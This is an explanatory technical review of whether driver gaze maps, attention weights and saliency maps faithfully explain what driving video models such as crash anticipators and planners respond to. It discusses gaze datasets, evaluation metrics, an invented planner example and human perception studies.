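# Driver gaze and attention maps as explanations of what driving video models focus on in critical situations

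## What do gaze maps and attention maps show, and what would make one a true explanation?

Driver gaze maps and attention maps are heat maps laid over road video. Researchers use them to explain computer models that process such video to predict crashes, choose steering angles or plan paths. Some show where people looked, or where a model predicts people would look. Others come from the driving model itself. Both kinds look similar, with a warm patch over a car or a pedestrian, so it is easy to read either as the reason for what the car did.

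*Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows a driver who has a green light and brakes hard because two pedestrians are crossing against the red. The gaze map for that frame marks several places at once. It pools the gaze of volunteers, at least four per video, who watched the clip later in a laboratory, so it doesn't record where the driver looked. A model that processed the same video highlights the crossing pedestrians but not the other pedestrians. That model only predicts where people look and doesn't brake or steer, so the example doesn't show what a driving model would have done if the pedestrians had stayed on the kerb.

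Such a model is a gaze predictor. Accident anticipation models predict from dashcam video that a crash is coming. Most compute a risk score from the current and earlier frames. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that scores several future moments separately and triggers an alert when any score passes a threshold. Some of the recent anticipators listed in *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) build on large general-purpose video models. A steering model turns camera images into a steering command. A planner outputs the car's intended path and speed, sometimes from a list of nearby objects instead of pixels. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains one system for both gaze prediction and planning.

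### Four kinds of map

Researchers make a recorded gaze map by using an eye tracker to record fixations, the short periods in which the eyes rest on one place. They pool the fixations of one or more viewers for a frame and blur each into a soft spot. A predicted gaze map is a model's estimate of the result. In *FocusDrive*, it is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, and training pushes the grid towards the recorded gaze. Both kinds of map describe human gaze, even when they are laid over a planner's input.

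*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes several ways in which gaze is an incomplete record even of human attention. The sharp centre of vision is only about two degrees wide, but people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, so a driver can notice a group of pedestrians waiting at the kerb from the corner of the eye. Drivers also look towards an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it anyway, a common error known as "looked but failed to see". Bright, moving billboards can distract them too. A warm patch on a gaze map therefore shows where the driver's eyes rested, but not whether the driver noticed what was there or acted on it, and a cold patch doesn't prove that the driver missed something.

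Attention weights are computed inside a neural network and set how much each image region or object contributes to a later step. The steering model in Kim and Canny's *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) divides the image into 200 cells, computes a weight for each cell and scales the cell's features by that weight before using them to steer. The weights add up to 1, so some cells receive weight even on an empty road. Some of these cells show trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs commonly stand. Kim and Canny therefore treat the highlighted regions as potential influences on the steering, some real and some spurious.

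More generally, a raw attention weight does not measure an object's causal effect on the output. In a transformer, the type of network behind many current planners, an attention step computes roughly y = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information carried by object i and αᵢ is the weight that sets how strongly that information enters the sum. The effect on the output also depends on what the information is and how later layers use y. A modest weight on a pedestrian can therefore change the output more than a large weight on a car whose information hardly bears on speed. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) draws this distinction between weight and causal effect for PlanT 2.0, a transformer planner.

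Researchers compute a saliency map backwards, from the output of a trained model to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image I₀ by their influence on a score S, such as the score for "dog". Near I₀ they approximate the score by a straight line, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the image. The saliency of a pixel is the size of its derivative, taking the largest value across the colour channels. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. (Grad-CAM, a popular later method, builds a coarser map from gradients with respect to the network's internal feature maps.)

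A saliency map is more directly linked to the output than attention weights are, but only locally. The derivative describes the effect of tiny changes to the current image. Removing a whole pedestrian from the road is a large change, and the derivative need not predict its effect.

### Three meanings of "this object matters"

*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) defines an object as risky if it influences the driver's behaviour. For example, a pedestrian at a junction is risky if the driver yields to them but would otherwise have gone straight through. The follow-up, *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021), keeps this definition. Calling an object risky is therefore a causal claim, and nobody can test it directly by replaying the same scene without the pedestrian. Li and colleagues instead train a model to predict "Go" or "Stop", delete one object at a time from the video, and choose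 the object whose deletion raises the "Go" score most. They observe a change in the model's output and infer from it why a human stopped. That inference needs checking, and they check it against human annotations of the cause.

An object can also matter because it ends up in the crash. Karim, Qin and Yin (2022), in *An Attention-guided Multistream Feature Fusion Network for Localization of Risky Objects*, collected 1,000 five-second accident clips and labelled every road user later involved in the accident as risky from the moment it first appeared. The car with the camera is not involved in the accident in 54.6% of the clips, so the label can fall on two distant cars that the filming driver never reacted to. It can also miss the cause of a hard stop, such as a pedestrian whom everybody avoids hitting. *NSF-HRPT* (2026) evaluates its accident anticipator partly by how precisely it identifies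 accident-related objects.

An object has model relevance if it changes the model's output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define relevance this way, as an object's impact on the autonomous vehicle's driving, and measure it with an object removal test. They remove the object from a simulated scene, leave everything else in place, and record how the planned speed and path change. If a planner slows for a plastic bag that no human would brake for and that plays no part in a crash, an explanation of the planner still has to name the bag.

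Much confusion in this field comes from switching between these meanings, and the terms add to it because "risk", "importance" and "relevance" have each been used for more than one of them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also list definitions on which an object is relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision. These definitions set a standard for what should matter to a car, which a badly trained planner can fail to meet in every frame.

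### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language models, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output will sound right but is not tied to the model it supposedly explains. Similarly, *FSDAM* (2025), a driving system that outputs both a driver-attention map and a written explanation, sometimes produces a map and a text that each look reasonable but do not support the same reason for the manoeuvre.

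Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured without human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also rule out human-made answer labels, because these encode what the model should have used, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. If a model anticipates a crash for a bad reason, the map has to show that reason. On this view, matching human gaze or the objects that annotators marked as involved in the crash shows only that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful.

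*Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (Karim, Li and Qin, 2021) describes its saliency maps as highlighting the pixels that causally affect an accident anticipator's decisions, but assesses their quality by comparing them with the gaze of 12 volunteers. This comparison is a good measure of plausibility, but it does not test the causal claim.

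Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which can be tested. If the claim is right, erasing the parts the map ranks highest should change the model's decision, while erasing the lowest-ranked parts should leave it unchanged. They warn that heat maps rest on a questionable assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, and they prefer grading faithfulness by degree to passing or failing a method. Six years later, how to measure faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

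A saliency map that resembles human gaze can also be faithful to the model. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that making saliency maps more human-like usually made them somewhat less faithful for models that classify images, but more faithful for models that detect objects in road scenes. Because the effect differs between kinds of model, it has to be measured in each case.

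### An invented scene

In this example with made-up numbers, a planner is driving behind another car while a pedestrian steps off the kerb near a bright billboard. With everything present, it plans a speed of 8 m/s. The table gives each object's share of human gaze, its attention weight in the planner, and the speed the planner chooses when only that object is removed.

| Object | Share of gaze | Attention weight | Planned speed without it | Change in speed |
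|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.60 | 0.55 | 8.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.35 | 12 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Billboard | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8 m/s | 0 m/s |

The planner is slowing for the pedestrian, but both maps rank the lead car first. An engineer who compared the maps would see them agree and might well report that the planner slows for the car ahead, as a person would. A more careful comparison would not expose the error, because the planned speed appears only in the removal columns and not in either map.

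The removal columns can also mislead, because they assume that each object affects the plan independently. With two pedestrians side by side, deleting either one might leave the planned speed at 8 m/s, so both would look irrelevant. Still, the main failure in the table is realistic. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a simulated junction where the attention weights highlight the car directly ahead, which is already leaving the junction and has no real effect on the plan, and miss the object crossing the vehicle's path.

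### Measuring how well two maps match

Studies of gaze and saliency mostly report a few standard scores. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analyses eight of them, three of which recur in the driving literature.

Correlation treats the two maps as two lists of numbers and divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations. A score of 1 means one map rises and falls in exact proportion to the other, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation penalises a false hot spot and a missed one equally. In the invented scene, the correlation between gaze and attention weights is 0.54, which seems fairly high. Between the attention weights and the changes in speed it is 0.11, and between gaze and the changes in speed it is −0.78. Three objects are far too few for serious statistics, but the example shows that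 two maps can resemble each other and both be poor guides to the output.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats each map as a probability distribution. If Q is the recorded gaze and P is the map under test, the divergence is Σ Q log(Q/P), with a tiny constant added in practice to avoid dividing by zero. Identical maps score 0, and higher is worse. The penalty is steep wherever people looked and the tested map is close to zero. For the invented scene, the divergence is 0.26, using natural logarithms. Moving 0.09 of attention weight from the billboard to the pedestrian changes the weights to 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. This improves the map as an explanation, since the weight moves from an object with no effect to the one that matters, but it raises the map's KL divergence from human gaze to 0.92.

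Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) uses individual fixations instead of a smoothed gaze map. It subtracts the tested map's mean from every cell, divides by the map's standard deviation, and averages the resulting values at the places where people fixated. For example, a map of five cells with values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A fixation on the last cell scores (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and a fixation on any other cell scores (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, so one of each would average 0.75. Chance is 0, and a negative score means that people tended to look where the map is below its average.

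These scores mean little without a baseline. On 300 photographs that people viewed freely, Bylinskii and colleagues found that using the same central blob for every picture gave an NSS of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.38, while a map made from one person's fixations reached 1.65 and 0.53. But on KL divergence, the single person's map scored far worse than a uniform map (6.19 versus 2.09), because one person's few fixations leave near-zero values in places where others looked.

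The baseline matters more for road video because drivers spend so much time looking straight ahead. Models can pick up this centre bias too. Xia and colleagues observe that gaze predictors trained on routine driving tend to become detectors of the road's vanishing point. The saliency maps that Karim and colleagues computed for their accident anticipator scored an NSS of 1.23, meaning that map values at human fixations averaged 1.23 standard deviations above the maps' mean. The right comparison is the score of a centre-only map on the same clips, not the 0.92 from everyday photographs.

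## How are drivers' gaze maps recorded and predicted for dangerous moments?

Most gaze data on dangerous moments comes from people who watched someone else's drive on a screen. Recording drivers with eye trackers on the road is more direct, but dangerous moments are rare, and when a pedestrian darts out, only one driver is there to see it. Researchers cannot repeat the moment with a second driver, and they can hardly stage it on a public road. Relying on screen viewers limits what the gaze maps, and the models trained on them, can show.

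### Gaze recorded in the car

DR(eye)VE, the best-known dataset from real roads, contains 74 five-minute drives, about 555,000 frames. Each video follows one of eight drivers, who wore a head-mounted eye tracker. Xia and colleagues count 464 braking events in the dataset, but the roads are quiet, with an average of one car and 0.04 pedestrians per frame.

Turning these recordings into gaze maps takes two steps, and both add error. First, the eye tracker locates gaze in the view from the driver's head, so software has to transfer the gaze points to the steadier video from a camera on the car's roof. It matches visual features between the two views and estimates a homography, a transformation that maps points from one image plane to another. Second, because one driver produces only a few gaze points per frame, each map combines points from about a second of video. A longer window captures more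 of the things the driver looked at, but those things move in the meantime, so the map can highlight a spot beside an object instead of the object itself.

*Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) measured the error from the first step. In most videos the median error was within 20 pixels, which is small in an image 1,920 pixels wide. But more than 13% of frames contained outliers, and half of those were off by more than 200 pixels, enough to move a fixation from a cyclist to a parked car. Errors were larger at night, in rain, and when the driver looked further to the side. The sideways errors matter because a driver who looks far to the side is often checking for traffic that could hit the car. The road camera also covers at most 120 degrees from left to right, while human vision covers about 200, so a look through the side window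 falls outside the frame.

Xia and colleagues raise the further objection that drivers also look at trees, buildings and the sky. With only one driver per video, it is hard to separate those glances from the ones that serve the driving, and better equipment would not solve this problem.

### Gaze recorded in the laboratory

For their own dataset, BDD-A (Berkeley DeepDrive Attention), Xia and colleagues showed recorded video to viewers. They selected braking events in busy areas from a large crowd-sourced collection of dashcam footage and cut each clip to run from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it. This gave 1,232 clips totaling about 3.5 hours, with an average of 4.4 cars and 0.25 pedestrians per frame.

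Forty-five people with more than a year of driving experience watched the clips on a monitor while an eye tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second. They had to imagine they were driving instructors in the passenger seat and press the space key whenever they would have corrected or warned the student. Each participant watched 200 clips, and at least four people watched each clip.

When several things need attention at once, people look at them in different orders, so the pooled gaze of four viewers may cover the pedestrian, the traffic light and the car ahead in a single frame. Pooling also reduces the effect of one viewer's glance at a tree. Four viewers is still a small number, but datasets with more viewers have far fewer clips. *DiffAttn* (2026), a gaze predictor based on a diffusion model (a type of network better known for generating images), uses BDD-A and two such datasets,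 which have 28 and 30 viewers per frame but only 16 videos each.

Xia and colleagues compared laboratory and in-car gaze on the same footage by showing laboratory viewers 200 ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE. The laboratory maps highlighted a larger share of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in view than the in-car maps did. In an online test, 32 people watched clips three times, first plain and then with each of the two maps overlaid in random order. They had to choose which map was closer to where a good driver would look, and they chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials.

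This test measures people's opinion of where a good driver should look, not where the driver did look, and nobody checked whether the highlighted objects had made anyone brake. The comparison was also uneven, because it set the pooled gaze of several viewers against the gaze of one driver, which contained errors from being transferred between camera views. Xia and colleagues say the result doesn't mean that laboratory maps are better in general.

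However, laboratory gaze does not always match gaze recorded in the car. Another dataset, MAAD, contains laboratory gaze for the DR(eye)VE videos, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared it with the original in-car recordings. The two looked similar when the driver had right of way. When the driver had to yield, in-car gaze had peaks at both edges of the frame, where drivers were looking at mirrors and out of side windows, while laboratory gaze stayed nearer the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the intersecting road, while the laboratory viewers mostly watched the middle of the picture or passing vehicles. They could hardly have followed the driver's gaze, because the video didn't show what the driver had turned to see.

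Laboratory viewers also cannot control the car, so a viewer who would have slowed down earlier still sees it continue as recorded. Kotseruba and Tsotsos noted in their 2021 review that recorded video can hardly reproduce the effect of a driver's actions on other road users. Several attentive viewers probably give a fuller map than one driver does when a hazard appears ahead of the car. But at a junction where the driver has to give way, the laboratory map can lack the glances that the driver's decision depended on.

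Kotseruba and Tsotsos found blur, reflections, obstructions or compression artefacts in nearly 37% of BDD-A's videos, and many clips stop abruptly before a junction or halfway through a turn.

### How the BDD-A predictor works

Xia and colleagues trained a model on these maps to predict where people would look in a new video. It works in four steps:

1. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that had already learned from a large collection of photographs, turns each frame into a grid of visual features. Its weights stay fixed. The grid has 64 columns and 36 rows, with 256 numbers in each cell.
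2. Three small trainable layers reduce the 256 numbers per cell to 8.
3. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, combines the current features with what came before. It is a convolutional type that keeps the grid layout, so the model retains where things are as well as what they are.
4. The model smooths the result and converts it into probabilities that add up to 1 over the 2,304 cells. Each probability is an estimate of how likely people are to look at that part of the frame.

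Training adjusts the model's weights to bring this grid closer to the recorded gaze map. Centre bias was a constant problem. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the model easily got stuck predicting a blob in the middle of every frame. A recurrent network without the grid layout also tended to highlight only the centre.

Even in clips chosen for braking, people look straight ahead much of the time, so Xia and colleagues changed how often the model trained on each frame. For every frame, they computed the KL divergence between its gaze map and the average gaze map of the whole clip. If viewers watch the car ahead for eight seconds and then all look at a cyclist on the right, the frames with the cyclist differ sharply from the clip's average, so the model trains on them more often. Frames with a divergence below 1 got a low but non-zero sampling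 weight. Between 1 and 3, the weights rose to make rare divergence values as frequent in training as common ones. Above 3, they stopped rising, to keep the model from overfitting to a few odd frames.

The scheme needs no hazard labels, which saves labeling work, but unusual gaze is only a proxy for danger. If the car ahead brakes hard, drivers all keep looking at the middle of the road, so the frame counts as ordinary. An eye-catching roadside billboard could make a safe frame count as unusual.

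On the test clips, the model with weighted sampling reached a KL divergence of 1.24 (lower is better). It scored 1.67 on the unusual frames, those whose gaze map diverged from the clip's average by more than 2. For comparison, Xia and colleagues scored a fixed map, the average of all the training gaze, which got 1.50 overall and 1.87 on the unusual frames. The model therefore learned something from the video, but its advantage over the fixed map is modest, and it is smaller on the frames that matter most. Weighted sampling contributed little to these scores. Without it, the model scored 1.24 overall and 1.71 on the unusual frames, and the uncertainty ranges for 1.67 and 1.71 overlap.

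A test on pedestrians is easier to interpret. Viewers had looked at 33% of the pedestrians that an object detector found in the test clips, so a model that highlighted pedestrians indiscriminately would be right about a third of the time. Viewers had looked at 48% of the pedestrians that the predictor highlighted (95% confidence interval 42% to 55%). The predictor therefore did more than detect pedestrians, but about half of those it highlighted were people the viewers had not looked at.

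Xia and colleagues also repeated their online test with predicted maps in place of in-car ones. People preferred the predicted map to the laboratory viewers' real one in 41% of 462 trials, where 50% would mean that they could not tell which was better. In the earlier test, people preferred the in-car map to the laboratory one in only 29% of trials. The predicted maps therefore looked more like good driving to these judges than the in-car maps did.

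### From braking to crashes

Braking clips mostly show accidents that somebody avoided. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *DADA*, extended laboratory gaze recording to crashes. They assembled DADA-2000 from public datasets and video-sharing sites. It contains 2,000 crash videos (658,476 frames) sorted into 54 types of accident. The filming car crashes in some videos and only passes by in others.

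The videos vary in length because they were not trimmed to a fixed length around the impact. An average video has about five seconds of normal driving, two seconds of accident and three and a half seconds of aftermath. The accident period starts when half of the object that will crash has come into view, which may be well before the impact, and ends when traffic moves normally again.

Twenty volunteers with at least three years of driving experience watched the clips in a darkened room and imagined that they were driving. At least five people saw each clip. Fang and colleagues kept the viewers' fixations separate within each frame instead of averaging them. They also did not pool gaze over time, as DR(eye)VE does, because pooling would blur the position of the object about to crash. They recorded how long each fixation lasted, which makes it possible to study how early people look at the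 crash object, as the next section discusses.

The procedure calls for some caution because each volunteer watched 40 clips in a row, all of the same accident type where possible. After ten videos of cars hitting motorbikes, a viewer may well start looking for motorbikes, which a driver on an ordinary trip would have no reason to do.

Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) collected a narrower dataset, EyeCar, for *MEDIRL*. It records where 20 people looked while watching rear-end collisions filmed from the car that crashes. Their model treats looking as a series of decisions. At each step it receives a sharp image of a small patch around the current fixation and a blurred image of everything else, then chooses the next fixation. It uses the recorded fixations of attentive drivers to infer a reward function, which scores each possible choice in a way that would explain the drivers' choices.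 It then searches for the fixation with the highest reward. Its predictions include the order of fixations, which a pooled gaze map omits.

### From warm patches to objects

Questions about a dangerous moment are usually about objects, such as whether people looked at the cyclist, but a gaze map marks only locations. *Where and What* (Rong, Kassautzki and colleagues, 2022) introduces a model that predicts which objects people look at. One network extracts features from the frame and passes them to two branches. One branch detects objects and draws a box around each, and the other predicts gaze on a 16 by 16 grid. An object's score is the highest predicted gaze value inside its box, and the object counts as looked at if its score passes a threshold.

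By this rule, BDD-A viewers looked at about 4 of the 10.5 objects in an average frame. They looked at fewer than one in five traffic lights, presumably because most lights apply to other lanes or directions. The rule favors large boxes, because a bus that fills a quarter of the frame will probably contain a spot with high gaze values somewhere, even if viewers were looking at a pedestrian in front of it.

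Rong and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted objects that are correct with the share of correct objects that are predicted. Their model reached 72.8%, while the fixed average map, which is the same for every frame, and the BDD-A predictor both reached 69.9%. At the level of objects, the BDD-A predictor therefore lost the advantage it had shown in Xia and colleagues' own test. The reason is centre bias, since 74% of the objects that people looked at were in the central area. Rong and colleagues' model scored 81.7% inside that area but 34.8% outside it, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often starts.

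Other researchers identify what a particular driver is looking at now, rather than predicting it, using one camera on the driver's face and another on the road. In *TransGaze-Object*, Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) recorded 35 professional drivers in dense traffic in Kanpur, India. Their model compares features of the face and eyes with the position and size of every object in view, then picks an object or the background. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 51% for estimating a gaze point first and then looking up the object at that point.

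*Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.9% for task-relevant objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, on road recordings from a different dataset, Look Both Ways. The system had to be recalibrated for each recording, and the traffic in Look Both Ways is much lighter, so this result doesn't show that the method would beat 60% in Kanpur. The same system identified 96% of targets in the laboratory. Identifying what a driver is looking at is still error-prone on real roads, even with a camera pointed at the driver's face.

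### Panoramic, few-shot and text-guided predictors

The older data has too few side and rear views, annotated examples, and maps for individual objects, and three recent lines of work each address one of these shortages.

*DriverGaze360*, by Govil, Stricker and Rambach, adds the missing side and rear views. Nineteen people drove in a simulator with three large front displays and two smaller pictures serving as mirrors, which together cover the full circle around the car. The dataset has about nine hours of driving and one million frames, including 85 minutes of safety-critical events such as a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. About 6% of gaze went to the rear view, in line with the 5 to 10% that earlier work reports for real driving.

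Recording gaze in a driving simulator is a sensible compromise. The person whose gaze is mapped is also steering and braking, and researchers can stage near misses repeatedly without hurting anyone. But because drivers know they are not in danger, they may look around less carefully than they would on a real motorway.

The accompanying predictor outputs a panoramic gaze map and the outlines of the road users, signs and lights that the driver looked at. Learning the outlines improved the gaze map slightly, lowering its KL divergence from 1.127 to 1.067. On the ordinary forward-facing videos of DADA-2000, the model's KL divergence was 1.654, slightly worse than the best older model's 1.646, but it scored best on the other three measures.

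Few-shot models, such as *FSDAM* with its paired map and text, learn from a small number of annotated examples. Text-guided models use language to direct the prediction. *From Scene to Object* (Ke, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-guided model called DualGaze-VLM, based on a general model that processes images and text. It can predict gaze for the whole scene or for one object that it has described in words, such as a black hatchback. The model uses its internal state at the start of the description as a query to strengthen the matching visual features, and a decoder then draws the map.

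Ke and colleagues had to construct the hatchback's gaze map because nobody had recorded gaze maps for separate objects. A language model located the hot spots in each recorded gaze map and named the objects there, a second model traced the objects' outlines, and a filter dropped outlines that contained little gaze. The part of the original map inside each remaining outline became that object's map. To counter centre bias, they also weighted training errors near the edge of the frame up to 15 times as heavily as errors in the middle.

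The table gives KL divergences from a comparison on W3DA, a benchmark that combines frames from DR(eye)VE, Look Both Ways, BDD-A and DADA-2000 with written explanations of why drivers looked where they did. MLNet and ERFNet are older networks that use only images, and LLada is another model that produces text along with its map.

| Model | Normal driving | Safety-critical | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
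| MLNet | 2.129 | 1.953 | 2.897 |
| ERFNet | 1.979 | 1.593 | 2.181 |
| LLada | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.927 |
| *FSDAM* | 1.408 | 1.222 | 1.838 |
| DualGaze-VLM | 1.229 | 1.106 | 1.700 |

The models that work with language perform much better than the others, and every model does worst on crashes. Ke and colleagues attribute the poor crash results to the videos, which contain watermarks, lens distortion and unfamiliar camera heights. Crashes may also be harder to predict. For single objects, DualGaze-VLM's divergence rises to 2.280, so its maps for a named car or pedestrian are much less accurate than its maps for a whole scene.

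Different papers report different scores for the same model on the same dataset. The BDD-A predictor scores 3.905 on DADA-2000 in Fang and colleagues' comparison and 1.820 in Govil and colleagues', because the result also depends on how each team prepares the maps and trains the models. Only comparisons within one table are very informative. Ke and colleagues' table has no row for a fixed average map, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from predicting that people look at the middle of the road.

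### How far a street map gets

*SCOUT+* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) suggests that road layout alone could predict much of where drivers look. Its model receives video and a street map of the 100 metres around the car. For comparison, Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained a version on only the street map, which shows the layout of the roads but no cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. On DR(eye)VE, this version reached a KL divergence of 1.14 (lower is better). The BDD-A predictor, trained on the same data with full video, scored 1.61, and the complete SCOUT+ model scored between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on how it combined the two inputs.

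On quiet roads, where drivers look evidently depends largely on the shape of the road, so a model can score well without detecting any hazards. On BDD-A, which has busier streets, the version without video did much worse, at 1.57 against 1.01.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also broke the scores down by situation, which few others do. On DR(eye)VE, the best version of SCOUT+ scored 0.69 when the driver kept the same lane and speed. At junctions without traffic lights, it scored 0.97 when the driver had right of way and 2.56 when the driver had to yield. This difference doesn't show in the overall average of 0.94, because most frames show a car driving straight on. For anyone who wants a predicted gaze map for a dangerous moment, the score on moments of that kind is more useful than the average.

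### What a predicted gaze map is about

In another test, Ke and colleagues showed 20 people 60 recorded gaze maps and 60 maps from DualGaze-VLM, and asked which were human. The participants judged 88% of the model's maps to be human, but only 56% of the real ones. Real gaze is untidy, and the model's maps fit people's idea of how a careful driver looks at the road better than careful drivers' own maps do. The model's maps are therefore highly plausible, in the sense of the previous section, but plausibility was a poor guide even to where people had looked, the one thing the model was trained to predict.

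A predicted gaze map contains no information about any other model, so it cannot explain a planner's behavior. Suppose an engineer runs a gaze predictor and a planner on the same video, and the predictor highlights a pedestrian just as the planner brakes. If the engineer then retrains the planner not to respond to pedestrians, the gaze predictor will still produce the same map.

*FocusDrive* uses the same mechanism, a pointer to a patch of the image, to predict gaze and to plan. But its developers evaluate gaze prediction on W3DA and planning on a separate benchmark, NAVSIM. For planning, the system learns to point to objects that a human annotator judged important, without eye-tracking data. A good score on W3DA shows that the system can predict where people look, but it doesn't show whether the planned path depends on the same objects. Checking that requires an object removal test.

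## Does a driver's gaze pick out the object that caused the driver's action?

A driver slows down at a junction while looking at a cyclist. It is natural to conclude that the driver slowed for the cyclist, but that conclusion needs three assumptions:

1. The driver was paying attention to what their eyes were on.
2. The driver used what they attended to when deciding what to do.
3. Without that object, the driver would have done something else.

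Using a gaze map to rule objects out also requires assuming that an object the driver never looked at played no part in the decision.

It is also hard to tell which object a driver was looking at. The gaze estimator in Cao and colleagues' system is off by about 4° on two standard sets of face images, before calibration to the individual driver. At a distance of 30 metres, 4° is about 2 metres, enough to confuse a pedestrian with the parked car beside them. When several objects are close to the estimated gaze point, the system favours the kinds of object that drivers usually look at, such as vehicles and pedestrians. This is sensible for monitoring drivers, but it would make the output poor evidence that drivers look at safety-relevant objects, because that assumption is partly built into the system.

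### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

More than 95% of the visual field lies outside the small central area of sharp vision, and drivers use a good deal of it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe experiments in which experienced drivers stayed in their lane using peripheral vision alone. Peripheral vision also helps drivers detect hazards and recognise road signs. However, drivers who have to rely on it respond slowly when the car ahead brakes, and struggle to tell apart objects that are close together. Noticing an object is still easier than identifying it, and may be all a driver needs to brake.

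Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying. They found that people constantly choose between moving their eyes and relying on blurrier peripheral vision. The choice depends on expertise, age, distraction and what the person already knows, so eye movements alone are a poor guide to what someone perceived. When people move their eyes, their attention reaches the target before their gaze does.

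Researchers can study covert attention, which shifts without eye movement, by having people keep their eyes still. In *Context-dependent modulation of spatial attention*, licensed drivers had to keep looking at a central point during simulated driving while the researchers studied how they processed things in the periphery. A gaze map from such an experiment would show a single dot, no matter where the drivers' attention went.

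The opposite failure, the "looked but failed to see" error, causes many crashes at junctions. Motorcycles are easy to miss because they are small and blend in with road markings, signposts and trees, while a car at the same distance appears as a large moving block of colour. Drivers who also ride motorcycles make fewer of these errors, which suggests that drivers' expectations are part of the problem.

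Some drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle may have seen it and then forgotten it. In the simulator experiments of *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, drivers who pulled out in front of another vehicle failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions. Their eye movements towards the motorcycles they failed to report did not differ substantially from those towards the ones they reported. When they failed to report a motorcycle, they had made more head movements and waited longer between first looking at it and pulling out, so they had more opportunity to forget it. The researchers could not be certain that the drivers had processed every motorcycle they looked at. Whether a driver forgot the motorcycle or never processed it, the gaze map can be nearly the same as that of a driver who knows it is coming.

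In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) tested the link between gaze and awareness on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked their eyes and the other road users. After each turn the driver parked and, about a minute after leaving the junction, tried to pick out the road users they had just met from a set of photographs, more than half of which were decoys. One of the researchers later judged which road users had been relevant, based mainly on whether they or the driver had to give way.

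| | Relevant road users | Irrelevant road users |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looked within 2° of them | 72.8% | 27.8% |
| Driver recognised them afterwards | 36.1% | 19.4% |

Gaze predicted whether a road user was relevant, but not whether the driver would recognise them. Drivers recognised 18% of the road users they had seen only at more than 10° from their line of gaze.

The recognition test was hard, and a minute is long enough to forget a passing car, so the low scores don't mean drivers missed most of the traffic. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The gaze measure also used only horizontal angles, so a glance at a sign above a pedestrian could count as a glance at the pedestrian. Still, if gaze were a good measure of awareness, it should have helped predict which road users the drivers remembered.

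### Glances that land on the wrong thing

A driver may notice an object that had nothing to do with their decision. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver who wants to go straight across a junction and glances right to check for traffic with right of way. The driver's eyes land on a conspicuous cyclist who is riding away, but the driver would have needed to make the same check if the road had been empty. Similarly, a driver who looks over their shoulder for overtaking cars may fixate on the guardrail and watch for the cars with peripheral vision.

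In cases like these, the absence of traffic can be the reason for the driver's action, as when a driver pulls out because nothing is coming. A list of the objects the driver looked at would omit this reason, and an object removal test could not find it because there is no object to remove.

Ahlström and colleagues propose classifying glances by their purpose instead of by the object they land on. This requires knowing the traffic rules, the intended route and the earlier glances. For instance, a driver's first look down a main road is probably to check for traffic, while a second may be to judge the gap. They accept that this takes interpretation and that analysts may disagree. It is also harder to automate than checking which object's bounding box contains the gaze point, which is presumably one reason most gaze datasets for driving models don't classify glances this way.

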